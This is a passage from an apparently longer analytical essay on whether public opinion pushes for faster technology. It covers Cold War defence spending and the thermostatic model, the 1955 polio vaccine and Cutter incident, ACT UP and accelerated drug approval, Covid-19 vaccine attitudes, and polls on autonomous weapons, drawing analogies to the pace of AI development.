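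Politicians acted on this demand. Bartels compared opinion in 108 congressional districts, measured by a 1980 election survey, with their representatives' votes on defence spending in November and December 1981. In 107 of the districts, the average respondent wanted higher spending. Representatives from the districts with the strongest demand backed the largest budgets, and those in safe seats responded about as strongly as those in close ones. Bartels estimated that public demand added almost $17 billion, about 10%, to that year's defence appropriation. The survey had only 19 respondents in a typical district, so he applied a statistical correction. He also acknowledged that the events in Iran and Afghanistan may have persuaded representatives directly, in which case they would have voted for some of the extra money even without public demand.

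By the time of those votes, much of the public demand for higher military spending had faded. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey* reported that this demand peaked in January 1981, the month Reagan took office, and had dropped by about half by November. Congress was responding to public opinion from a year earlier, and it put much of the new money into weapons programmes whose costs would run for years.

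The thermostat is one explanation for the drop, since Reagan had already obtained extra money for 1981 and in March asked for $26 billion more for 1982 than his predecessor, Jimmy Carter, had requested. Another is that the hostages had come home in January. Opinion often jumps in a crisis and falls back once the crisis leaves the news, whatever the government does. Political scientists call this jump a rally, a term they first applied to presidents' approval ratings. A severe recession and cuts to social programmes then gave people other uses for the money.

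Smith, in *Red in the Morning*, saw the surge of 1980 as mostly a short-term reaction to events, which had worn off by 1982, when the "too little" share was back near its 1978 level. He thought demand fell further by 1985 because more people believed the military now had what it needed. His account is plausible, but a kinder view of the Soviet Union may also explain some of the later decline, since the share of Americans who gave it the worst possible rating fell from a peak of 45% in 1982 to 27.5% by 1986. It can't explain the first part of the fall, because demand for arms had already halved when that share peaked.

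The same survey recorded a different kind of rally in 1991, when interviews took place around the time of the American-led victory over Iraq in the Gulf War. Television viewers had watched guided bombs hit their targets. Between 1990 and 1991, the share who said the country spent too much on defence fell from 44% to 27%, but the share who said "too little" rose only from 11% to 14%. Most of the shift was to "about right", which rose from 45% to 59%. By 1993 all three figures were within a point of their 1990 levels. One war isn't enough to show whether military success creates demand, but after this one people seem to have been briefly content with the forces they had, which is closer to permitting military spending than to demanding more of it.

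### Wanting arms and arms control

Americans who asked for more weapons still wanted to limit them. In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, began urging peace groups to unite behind a nuclear freeze, an agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea spread quickly, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. In November 1980, in the election that Reagan won, the freeze passed in 59 of the 62 western Massachusetts towns that voted on it. In the autumn of 1982, it passed in nine of ten states, in votes that covered about a third of the national electorate. Five polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favour and 20% against.

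Most of this came after the demand for higher spending had subsided, but support for agreements had been growing all along. Smith found that support for major efforts to reach a nuclear agreement with the Soviet Union rose from 58% in 1975 to 71% in 1984, a period that includes the surge of 1980. Some people held both views at once. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* (1983) reports a Gallup poll in which most evangelicals approved of Reagan's policies on nuclear arms and would also have supported a freeze under the right conditions. Their answers were similar to those of the general public.

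Americans' support for halting nuclear weapons production depended most on whether the Soviet Union would stop too. In the Chicago Council's survey of 1,547 adults, more than half wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons if the Soviets agreed to do the same. Only minorities wanted to stop alone or to carry on regardless. Americans later gave similar answers to conditional questions about autonomous weapons. The House of Representatives also backed both arms and arms control. On 4 May 1983, it passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149 (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, 1983). Twenty days later, it approved money for the MX, a new long-range nuclear missile, by 239 to 186 (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 123*, 1983).

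Nincic (1988), in *The United States, the Soviet Union, and the Politics of Opposites*, argues that Americans usually wanted both toughness and conciliation towards Moscow, and worried most about whichever the current president was neglecting. They therefore wanted a harder line from presidents they thought too soft, and arms talks from presidents they thought too belligerent.

### Following the budget or following leaders

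In the thermostat model, people react to what governments do, while in a rival theory they react mostly to what leaders say. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that people pick up messages from politicians, experts and the press, reject those that clash with their existing loyalties, and answer surveys with whatever comes to mind first. People who follow politics closely hear the most messages, so they move furthest towards the shared view when leaders agree, and move apart when leaders split by party. Adam Berinsky applied a similar theory to military conflict in *In Time of War* (2009), and argued that American support for wars from the Second World War to Iraq depended more on whether party leaders agreed than on events such as casualties.

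On this account, demand rose in 1980 because candidates told voters that the country had fallen behind. Some evidence supports this. The Republican platform accused Carter of neglecting defence and making massive cuts, although Bartels shows that Carter's first three defence appropriations had roughly kept pace with inflation.

The two theories differ most clearly when a leader gets more money for arms and keeps asking for more. If people follow cues, the leader's supporters should keep wanting more, but if they behave like a thermostat, even the supporters should become satisfied. Reagan kept calling for large increases after 1981, yet public demand fell throughout his first term. This is hard to explain if people simply follow the president. Zaller's theory can explain it more easily, because people could also take cues from others. The Chicago Council also questioned 341 prominent people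 in government, business, the press and elsewhere, and they too had turned against further large increases, so the public may have been following them.

Comparing groups of voters is a better test. Cues from divided parties should push Republicans and Democrats apart, especially those who follow politics closely, whereas news of a bigger budget should lower demand in both parties. In *Dynamics of Representation*, Wlezien found that people responded to defence appropriations across parties and levels of education, but found that better-educated people responded more strongly to changes in spending on social programmes, as Zaller's theory would predict if they also follow politics more closely.

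Witko (2003), in *Cold war belligerence and U.S. public opinion toward defense spending*, measured how belligerent American and Soviet leaders were in words and actions, and found that American opinion responded only to changes on the American side. This is the most direct evidence here against the idea that the rival itself drives demand for arms. Soviet behaviour may still have influenced opinion indirectly, because American leaders often hardened their tone in response to it, and most voters would have learned of it partly through them.

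Short-term polls from the period give mixed evidence on whether the president could sway public opinion on defence. A survey of 1,019 registered voters for TIME in December 1982 found that 56% thought Reagan's defence budget could be cut without endangering the country, down from 66% in October. Appropriations had not fallen in those two months, so persuasion by the president is a natural explanation. But support for the MX missile had dropped to 35%, from 45% in September 1981, even though the pollsters called shortly after Reagan promoted it on television.

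The theories are partly compatible. Wlezien uses dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in for P*, and leaders can affect how much people dislike a foreign country. Leaders may therefore help to set the level of defense spending the public prefers, and demand for more stops once the budget reaches that level.

### Where the model holds, and what people know

In *Representing Defense*, Eichenberg and Stoll studied five countries and found that opinion in all of them responded to recent changes in defence spending much as Wlezien's model predicts. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the threat had plainly grown, but Gallup reported that fewer Americans than before said defence spending was too low, probably because President George W. Bush had already raised it.

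The model works less well for other policies. A 1% increase in defence appropriations lowered Wlezien's measure of demand by 2.7 points, but a 1% increase in social spending lowered demand for social programmes by only about 0.2 points. He found no reliable response for crime, foreign aid or space exploration, and suggested that people pay little attention to decisions in those areas. Pacheco (2013), in *The thermostatic model of responsiveness in the American States*, also found that the response depends on an issue's salience. Atkinson, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, argue that the thermostatic model describes issues on which the parties disagree, while opinion on cultural questions follows long trends as a society's values change.

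Even for defence, Thomas Hartley and Bruce Russett missed the effect, reporting in 1992 that the public did not adjust its demands to policy. Wlezien replied that they had averaged each year's polls together. Most of the response comes soon after Congress decides, so an average mixes answers from before and after the decision.

A more basic objection is that most people know too little to behave like a thermostat. Surveys in the 1980s found that about three-quarters of Americans believed the country had a fairly effective defence against nuclear weapons, when it had none. People who are wrong about this are unlikely to know the size of the Pentagon's budget. But the model only needs them to know the direction of policy, and perhaps whether a change is large or small. They most likely learn this from the news. Wlezien found that people responded to appropriations, which are announcements,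 and not separately to the money the government later spent. In the Niskanen Center podcast *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and his co-author Stuart Soroka report that newspapers and television give a good signal of which way spending is heading, and that the public as a whole picks it up. The model would fail wherever the news got the direction wrong.

### What a thermostat for AI would need

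To test the model on AI, researchers would need to measure R by asking similar samples the same question about pace, in the same words, every year. Single polls by different organisations, such as Pew and AP-NORC, do not make a series. Wlezien's 15 yearly changes were barely enough for a test, and an AI series of that length would not be complete until about 2040.

The pace of AI, P, is harder to measure because AI has no equivalent of the defence budget, which Congress votes on every year and newspapers report as up or down. The computing power that companies use to train models is measurable, but most people don't follow it and so can't respond to it. New chatbots, data centres and layoffs are more visible, though each shows only part of the pace. Pollsters could ask people whether AI has sped up or slowed down over the past year, but people who dislike AI may be quicker to say that it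 has sped up. A count of news stories about faster or slower development would avoid that problem.

For P*, researchers would need to track fear of China separately from what people hope to gain from AI and what they think could go wrong, since any of these could change how fast people want AI to move.

The pace of AI development would also have to vary. If it only accelerates, a growing majority for "too fast" could mean that development has moved further beyond the pace people have wanted all along, or that people now want slower development than they used to. A slowdown would help distinguish these explanations. If companies or governments slowed development while views of China and of AI's benefits and dangers stayed the same, the thermostatic model predicts that more people would say AI was moving too slowly.

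## When patients and parents wanted medicines sooner, 1955–2020

People who want a medicine sooner are usually asking for the release of something that already exists, at least in small amounts, whereas Americans who told the General Social Survey that the country spent too little on defence were asking the government to build more. People who want a medicine also expect to take it themselves or give it to their children, so they would be among the first to suffer if it proved dangerous. Many American parents demanded the polio vaccine for their children in 1955, and a smaller but better organised group demanded AIDS drugs in the late 1980s. In 2020, though, most Americans worried more that a Covid-19 vaccine would come too fast than that it would come too slowly.

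### The Salk vaccine and the Cutter incident

Polio is a viral infection that can paralyse a child for life. In 1952 the United States had more than 21,000 paralytic cases, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Women's Work* (2025). Ordinary Americans helped pay for a vaccine through the March of Dimes, the yearly appeal of a charity that funded the virologist Jonas Salk. In 1954, 1.8 million children took part in a trial of his vaccine, the largest trial in medical history according to *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products*, by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator. That October, before the results were known, the charity ordered enough vaccine for nine million children so that manufacturers would have it ready.

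On 12 April 1955, researchers announced that the polio vaccine was 60% to 90% effective. The US government licensed it within hours, according to *‘Injections-While-You-Dance’*, a study of how Britain promoted the vaccine. The historian David Oshinsky says in PharmaLive's *Polio Vaccine Found Safe And Effective 60 Years Ago* that "every parent wanted it now" and did not want to wait for another polio season. But parents had no time to protest between the announcement and the licence. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, attribute the haste to political pressure, and officials may have been responding to a demand they expected, as Truman may have done with the hydrogen bomb. Officials also faced a deadline, because most of the children were to be vaccinated at school before the summer holidays.

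For the next two weeks, people complained mainly that there was too little vaccine. On the night of 26 April, federal officials learned that six children had been paralysed after receiving vaccine made by Cutter Laboratories in California. Salk's method used formaldehyde to kill the virus, but some of Cutter's batches still contained live virus. The Surgeon General, Leonard Scheele, stopped the use of Cutter's vaccine the next day. By 7 May, when he suspended the whole programme, doctors and nurses had given more than four million injections.

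Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, counted 204 cases associated with Cutter's vaccine, of which 158 were paralytic and 11 fatal. Of these people, 79 had been vaccinated, 105 were relatives of vaccinated people, and 20 were others in the community. A later count, in *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*, gives 260 cases, with 94 among the vaccinated. In both counts, more than 60% of the victims had never received the vaccine. The vaccine was withdrawn too late to protect most of them. Dates in Nathanson and Hall's *A Summary of Data On Cases of Poliomyelitis* (1955) show that all but three of the 105 relatives fell ill after 30 April.

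Haste was only part of the cause. *The Cutter Incident*, Treanor's (2006) review of Paul Offit's history of the episode, lists several failures, including that the manufacturers did not fully understand the process used to kill the virus. According to Dhawan and colleagues, the Swedish virologist Sven Gard had already presented research suggesting that the process did not work reliably. Slower licensing might not have made anyone listen to him. But haste did remove a safeguard. Laboratories had tested the trial vaccine in triplicate, whereas after licensing the government relied mainly on manufacturers' own tests. Within three weeks of the suspension, experts and manufacturers agreed on larger samples, a second test for live virus and a final test after bottling. Requiring these precautions before April would have delayed the vaccine by weeks rather than years.

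The early release probably still prevented more paralysis than it caused. In upstate New York, Langmuir and colleagues reported 20.9 paralytic cases per 100,000 unvaccinated children aged six to ten between late May and October, against 4.0 among vaccinated ones. If that difference held for all four million injections given by 7 May, they prevented almost 700 paralytic cases that season, about four times the number associated with Cutter's vaccine. This is a rough estimate, because polio rates varied from place to place and the New York comparison was not randomised. It also compares the rushed programme with no programme. A programme that started a few weeks later with better tests might have kept most of the benefit without the Cutter cases.

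NORC's *Public Attitudes Toward Polio Vaccine* (1956) reports a survey of about 2,300 adults, interviewed between June and August 1955. Only 17% of parents expressed doubts or fears about the vaccine, while about two in five said a child of theirs had been vaccinated or would be that year. Most of the others said their children were the wrong age or there was not enough vaccine. Among parents of children aged six to nine, the group most likely to be offered it, the share who had vaccinated a child or expected to do so rose from 59% before mid-July to 72% afterwards. Only 6% of the public blamed Cutter for the difficulties and delay. NORC concluded that people were less indignant than many had believed at the time. The public was later less alarmed by Sputnik, too, than journalists assumed.

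Dhawan and colleagues, by contrast, write that the incident shook trust and that vaccination rates fell significantly around the world. The two accounts can both be true, because NORC asked only Americans, and asked what they expected rather than what they later did. Americans may have stayed calm partly because they could see officials acting. Scheele had stopped the programme, and The New York Times printed the government's reports on the investigation on its front page for a month. Vaccination resumed from 13 May under stricter rules, and Langmuir and colleagues found no evidence against any batch released under them. The government also expanded the small laboratory that oversaw vaccines into a separate division.

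### ACT UP and accelerated approval

Parents in 1955 wanted a vaccine that had just passed a very large trial, whereas AIDS patients wanted drugs before such trials were finished, because many expected to die first. In March 1987, the FDA approved AZT, the first drug against HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. AZT was toxic, and its benefits did not last. That month, activists in New York founded the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, or ACT UP.

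On 11 October 1988, about 1,500 activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, to demand faster research, development and approval of AIDS drugs, according to the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA*. They chanted "Fifty-two will die today / Seize control of the FDA!", as WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters* (2025) recounts, and police arrested nearly 175 of them. They also wanted a say in the process, and OutHistory's *ACT UP Demonstrations at the FDA* lists secrecy and the exclusion of people with AIDS among their complaints. Some lay down with mock tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo", according to the David Wojnarowicz Foundation. The tombstone protested trials that gave some dying people an inert treatment instead of the drug, so that researchers could get good evidence of whether the drug worked.

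Eight days later, the FDA announced faster procedures for drugs against life-threatening diseases. ACT UP was not the only cause, since officials must have begun work on the procedures before the protest, and conservatives who wanted less regulation had long asked for quicker approvals. But the activists kept up the pressure and learned enough pharmacology to argue with scientists in detail. POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, credits them with redesigning trials in ways the FDA adopted. From 1989, thousands of patients who could not join a trial received the experimental drug ddI before its approval.

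In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition once trials show an effect on a surrogate endpoint. This is an indirect measure reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For HIV, the measure was at first the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells the virus destroys. For cancer, it is often whether tumours shrink. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or better.

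Some of the activists soon doubted surrogate endpoints such as CD4 counts. In 1993 the Concorde trial, which followed 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms, found that those who took AZT early had higher CD4 counts but did not live longer than those who waited. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, an offshoot of ACT UP, asked the FDA not to give accelerated approval to a new drug, saquinavir, before a larger trial. Its members had fought for early access, but they now feared that patients would keep choosing drugs without knowing which ones worked. Other activists were furious. The FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995 and two related drugs within months, and doctors combined them with older ones. The American death rate from HIV fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997. The activists who wanted speed were therefore right about these drugs, although the early use of AZT had shown why others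 wanted stronger trials.

Most accelerated approvals since then have been for cancer drugs. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) studied about 179,000 patients who received cancer drugs under accelerated approvals granted between 2012 and 2020. All were covered by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. About 45% took a drug for a use in which it was shown to lengthen life, and 17% took one for a use that later lost its approval. Early access added an estimated 76,000 years of life, an average of about five months per patient, but three approvals accounted for more than two-thirds of the gain. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life added.

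These averages can mislead, because a drug that does not lengthen life may still relieve symptoms. But *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, which covers 1992 to 2022, reports that only 14 of the 35 confirmatory trials that reported on quality of life found a significant benefit. Drugs with a proven survival benefit typically took 2.2 years to reach full approval. The others typically took 3.7 years, so they spent longer on the market with their value unconfirmed.

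### Covid-19 vaccines in 2020

Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Now Divided Over Whether To Get COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) reports a survey of 10,093 adults in September 2020, the month the American death toll passed 200,000. The survey posed the trade-off fairly, asking whether respondents were more concerned that vaccine approval would move "too fast without fully establishing it is safe and effective" or "too slowly, creating unnecessary delays" in access. Seventy-eight percent were more concerned about approval moving too fast, and 20% about it moving too slowly. The share who would definitely or probably take a vaccine had fallen from 72% in May to 51%.

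Another poll that month, COVID Collaborative's *Americans' Views on a COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020), found that 85% of respondents thought it important for the country to have a vaccine, but about 80% feared that officials would rush approval for political reasons. President Trump had suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the November election. In a poll covered by The Washington Times (2020), 85% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans worried that the FDA would give in to political pressure. Distrust of Trump cannot fully explain the concern about haste, however, because 69% of Republicans told Pew Research Center that they too were more concerned about approval going too fast than too slowly.

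The fearful Americans in Pew's poll and the trusting parents of 1955 were polled at different stages of a vaccine's development. In May 1954, when Salk's trial had only just begun, 60% of those who had heard of the polio vaccine told Gallup that they would take it and 31% that they would not. In the summer of 2020, 65% said they would take a Covid-19 vaccine and 35% said they would not. Enthusiasm for the polio vaccine was higher after the trial had succeeded, when 84% planned to have their child vaccinated, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*. Pew asked its question before any large Covid-19 vaccine trial had reported, so many of the 78% may simply have wanted to see results first. The thermostatic model suggests that they were also reacting to the billions of dollars the government was already spending to get a vaccine in record time.

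In October the FDA told companies it wanted about two months of safety data after the final dose, which made approval before the election very unlikely. Successful trial results followed in November. Financial Advisor reported on a Pew survey showing that by December, 75% of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence that the process would produce a safe and effective vaccine, up from 65% in September, and 60% intended to take one. The stricter rule, the trial results and the end of the campaign came too close together to tell how much each contributed to the rise in confidence.

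### Accepting a risk and imposing one

Most Americans did not want a faster Covid-19 vaccine, even though the threat was deadly and visible. One difference from AIDS is that a patient with months to live had little to lose by trying a bad drug, while a healthy adult in 2020 risked her health and had other ways to protect herself while she waited. Trust in the regulator mattered too, but distrust could make people want either more speed or more caution. ACT UP distrusted the FDA because it was slow, while many Americans in 2020 worried that it might approve a vaccine too quickly.

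The people who wanted speed also differed in how well they were organised. Patients dying of AIDS knew they were affected and could find each other, so 1,500 of them and their supporters could put more pressure on an agency than the fifth of Americans who worried about delay in 2020. People whom a hasty release will harm rarely know it beforehand, so the relatives who caught polio from vaccinated children could not have formed a pressure group in March 1955, before the vaccine was released.

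Those relatives also show the difference between accepting a risk and imposing one. People accept a risk when they understand it and agree to bear it, and impose one when it falls on others who have not agreed. An AIDS patient who took an untested drug mostly accepted a risk. Parents in 1955 accepted one on behalf of their children and unknowingly imposed one on their families and neighbours. A regulator who withholds a drug also imposes a risk on patients who would rather take it, which was the strongest part of ACT UP's case. But even the kind of early access ACT UP wanted burdens others, since taxpayers pay for drugs that may not work, and later patients have less evidence to go on if companies are slow to finish their trials.

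Some of this carries over to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Delay can lead to deaths if such models would speed up medical research, and patients waiting for a cure could reasonably ask for them sooner. Giving a new model to a few vetted users first resembles early access to a drug, and the company may likewise learn about some harms only after a wide release. But the United States has no agency that must approve a frontier model before its release, as the FDA must approve a drug, so people who want speed would have to trust the companies instead. A model's release is also harder to undo. Scheele could stop the use of Cutter's vaccine in a day, though not the infections already spreading, but no one can recall a model once strangers have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make it work).

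The comparison with medicines fails most clearly on consent. Researchers can try a drug on a few hundred volunteers before anyone else is exposed, but a company cannot use volunteers to test whether a model will help criminals attack hospitals. The patients in those hospitals may never have used the model or wanted it released. If 60% of voters asked for faster release, the other 40% and people in other countries who had no vote would also bear the risk. Governments often impose risks by majority decision, as when they set speed limits, so this does not rule out a faster release. But unlike AIDS patients, these voters could not say that they were mainly risking their own lives.

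## Experiments on public support for autonomous weapons, 2013–2026

Researchers have run survey experiments on autonomous weapons, which nobody did on dreadnoughts or Sputnik, and some of these test directly whether news of another country's programme changes people's answers. But polls about these weapons are weaker evidence of what people want than a parent's decision to vaccinate a child, because respondents risk little by how they answer. The weapons would mostly endanger soldiers and foreign civilians, and few respondents expect ever to encounter one.

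### Opposition in 2013, and what weakened it

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It relied partly on the Martens Clause of the Hague Conventions on the laws of war, under which states must respect "the requirements of the public conscience" even where no specific rule covers a weapon. Human Rights Watch had only anecdotes about what the public thought, so Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran a survey.

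In May 2013, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans Carpenter's questions about fully autonomous weapons. Carpenter published the results in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) on the international affairs blog Duck of Minerva. She found that 55% opposed the weapons, 26% favoured them and 18% were not sure. Almost 40% were strongly opposed, and only 10% were strongly in favour. In a second question, 53% backed a new international campaign for a ban.

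Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. According to her longer account in openDemocracy, *How scared are people of "killer robots" and why does it matter*, opponents most often wrote that a machine could not judge a situation as a person can, and many found the idea frightening. Supporters most often wanted to protect American troops, though the troops themselves may not have wanted this protection. A 2013 press release from her university, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'*, put opposition among people on active duty at 73%. That figure is shaky because a sample of 1,000 can include very few of them, but veterans (63%) and people with family in the military (62%) were also more opposed than average.

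Critics of the campaign suspected that the phrase "killer robots" was itself frightening people into opposing the weapons. Carpenter tested this by using that phrase for a random half of her respondents and "fully autonomous weapons" for the rest, and the answers barely differed. With 500 people in each half, she could have missed a difference of about six points, but not one large enough to explain opponents' two-to-one lead.

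Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, suspected that people would answer differently if they knew what the weapons were for. In an article published in 2016, he asked some respondents a question much like Carpenter's, with no context, and found 48% opposed, 38% in favour and 15% unsure. Other respondents read that the weapons would protect American troops from attack, that they worked better than the alternatives, or that they did not. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary and when people heard that other countries were developing them. In a lecture covered by The Colgate Maroon-News in *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said that moral qualms went away once people learned that America's adversaries already had such programmes.

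That claim was too strong, at least for many respondents. Carpenter replied on Duck of Minerva that 50% of Horowitz's respondents remained opposed even after he told them to assume that the weapons were necessary and effective. Her figure is slightly above his 48% baseline, which makes little sense if the descriptions lowered opposition, so she was probably quoting a different question. Either way, many Americans still opposed the weapons after hearing a good case for them.

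Carpenter had three objections to Horowitz's experiment. She argued that a researcher who wants to know what people believe should not first tell them what to assume. She also thought the assumptions were one-sided, because Horowitz described weapons that saved soldiers but none that malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians, although her own respondents had raised those fears unprompted. Finally, she said he had measured when people will set their conscience aside for practical reasons, rather than their conscience itself. She compared this with polling on torture, which some Americans accepted when a pollster described an emergency in which it would work, but which a majority opposed throughout George W. Bush's presidency.

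In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience, only to show that opposition depends on context. Carpenter had already shown that people started out opposed, so he left out descriptions of faulty weapons to see whether that opposition would survive the best case for the weapons. He also pointed to weaknesses in her method: people who dislike all weapons will say they oppose autonomous ones, and people often struggle to put moral feelings into words.

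Carpenter and Horowitz were partly asking different questions. Carpenter wanted to know what people think is right, and Horowitz wanted to know what they might accept after hearing an argument. Horowitz's question is more useful for predicting how a public would behave in an arms race, because its leaders would tell it that soldiers' lives were at stake and that the enemy was ahead. But Carpenter's complaint about one-sidedness applies here too. Voters in a real debate would also hear from people who thought the weapons were dangerous, while Horowitz's experiment shows how people respond when they hear only from supporters.

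### The same question in 28 countries

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch helped to found, wanted evidence from outside the United States. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 18,795 adults in 26 countries in late 2018. It reported in *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of…* (2019) that 61% opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war and 22% supported it. Opposition was 56% in a similar survey in January 2017 and 62% when Ipsos asked again in 28 countries in December 2020, according to Human Rights Watch.

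The campaign paid for these polls, and the question was not quite neutral. Ipsos began by telling people that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of the weapons, which may have reminded some of them of reasons to worry. But it also explained clearly what the weapons would do and how they differed from human-controlled drones. It did not mention any rival.

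The countries differed widely in 2018:

| Country | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| India | 50% | 37% |
| Israel | 41% | 41% |
| Brazil | 36% | 46% |
| China | 32% | 60% |
| United States | 24% | 52% |
| South Korea | 15% | 74% |
| Turkey | 12% | 78% |

India and Israel were the most favourable, and both have fought several wars with hostile neighbours. But hostile neighbours do not seem to explain the support, because South Koreans were among the most opposed even though North Korea has nuclear weapons and enough artillery near the border to shell Seoul. The Indian result may also not represent the whole country. Ipsos surveyed only 576 people there, all online and under 65, and warned that its samples in countries with limited internet access represent a richer and better connected part of the population. The same warning applies to Israel, Brazil, China and Turkey.

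Turkey offers a small test of whether success in war creates support for autonomous weapons. In the autumn of 2020, Turkish-made drones helped Azerbaijan win a war against Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh, and the drones became a source of national pride in Turkey. A few weeks later, Ipsos found that 73% of Turks opposed autonomous weapons, five points fewer than in 2018. With samples of about 500, that change could be chance. But the drones had human operators, so Turks could admire them and still object to weapons that chose their own targets.

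### When other countries build them first

Gallup's conditional question about autonomous weapons comes from a survey of 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. It helps to see the results beside the other American ones:

| Survey | Subject of the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, 2013 | The weapons in general | 26% | 55% |
| Horowitz, 2016 | The weapons in general | 38% | 48% |
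| Ipsos, 2018 | Their use in war | 24% | 52% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Their development by the United States | 39% | 48% |
| Gallup, 2025 | The same, if other nations develop them first | 53% | 32% |

Close to half of respondents were opposed whenever the question left out other countries. Support varied more, but the table does not show a trend. Horowitz used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit rather than a cross-section of the country. Ipsos asked about using the weapons, and people can want their country to develop a weapon while hoping it is never used.

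Both Gallup questions asked about the United States developing autonomous weapons for use in conflicts with other countries, and the second added the condition that other nations had developed them first. Vigers and Lall describe opinion as shifting when Americans consider this possibility, and they do not mention random assignment. If the same people answered both questions, as in the 2018 Brookings survey, they could see what had changed, and some may have read the second question as an invitation to reconsider. The condition also made the weapons easier to support, because a country that builds second cannot be accused of starting the race.

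Axios reports that strong support rose by 13 points to 25%, which accounts for nearly all of the increase in overall support. Milder support stayed at about 27% or 28%, presumably because some people moved into that group from opposition while others left it for strong support.

The survey also suggests that feeling threatened does not by itself explain why people want these weapons. Vigers and Lall report that 87% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, and 43% thought it very likely. Although most respondents therefore already expected the danger, only 39% said yes when Gallup asked whether the country should develop the weapons. Their answers changed in response to the idea of other nations having this particular weapon first.

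In *AI on the Battlefield*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) ran a survey experiment with 2,500 Americans, telling some of them that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. Support rose among people who read that rivals were doing so, as the race argument predicts, but it also rose among people who read that allies were.

DiGiuseppe and his co-authors conclude that security concerns can override opposition to weapons that many people consider taboo. This may be right about rivals, but Americans have little reason to fear an ally's weapon. They may infer from an ally's programme that the weapon works, that decent countries find it acceptable, or that it is coming whatever they think. They may also dislike the idea of their country falling behind any other, which is closer to national pride than to fear. News about a rival could prompt the same reactions, so a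 rise in support after such news doesn't show that people were frightened.

The experiment also found that news of foreign competition did not change people's support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield, a question the earlier conditional polls had left open. This fits the ranking described earlier, in which people would most like nobody to have the weapon, because learning that a rival has started gives them no reason to stop wanting a treaty. With 2,500 people divided into several groups, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points, but it would probably have detected a large shift against limits.

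### Mistakes and enemies

Much of the opposition to autonomous weapons may rest on a belief that they make mistakes. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguish objections that better technology could remove, such as the fear that a weapon will hit the wrong people, from those it could not, such as the view that being killed by a machine violates human dignity. If most opponents have the first kind of objection, opinion could change as the weapons improve.

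To test this, they asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations operation against insurgents in which a commander could send either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. The story had five versions, which varied the risk of each drone misidentifying its target and whether the text made clear that the military leadership would be responsible for civilian deaths. Each person read one randomly chosen version and said which drone they preferred.

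Americans were initially substantially averse to an autonomous drone, but many switched to it when they read that it was even slightly less likely to misidentify a target. Making the commanders responsible had no detectable effect. In a follow-up survey, the researchers found only limited evidence that people who cared about human dignity were more opposed.

These results don't fit well with the reasons people give for opposing autonomous weapons. When Ipsos asked opponents in 2018 what concerned them, 66% said that machines should not be allowed to kill, 54% that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 45% that they would be prone to technical failures. In the experiment, accuracy mattered most and accountability seemed not to matter. People may give a moral reason because it sounds better than "I don't trust it". Or those with moral objections may not have changed their minds, and the people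 who switched had been worried about accidents all along. The second explanation fits Carpenter's view better, and the experiment does not rule it out.

Rosendorf and his co-authors suggest that the public may increasingly demand autonomous weapons if they prove better at telling targets apart. If so, visible success in war could change opinion. But their respondents chose between two drones that the commander already had. Preferring the more accurate one is very different from wanting the government to build it faster, and the scenario did not mention what might go wrong if the government rushed.

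In a later experiment, *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested whether the type of enemy affects public support for autonomous weapons. Earlier studies had often described strikes on terrorists, which could have inflated approval, and almost all had surveyed Americans. The researchers surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and varied both the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. They registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to select favorable results afterwards. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, information about risk changed opinion in much the same way in all four countries, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

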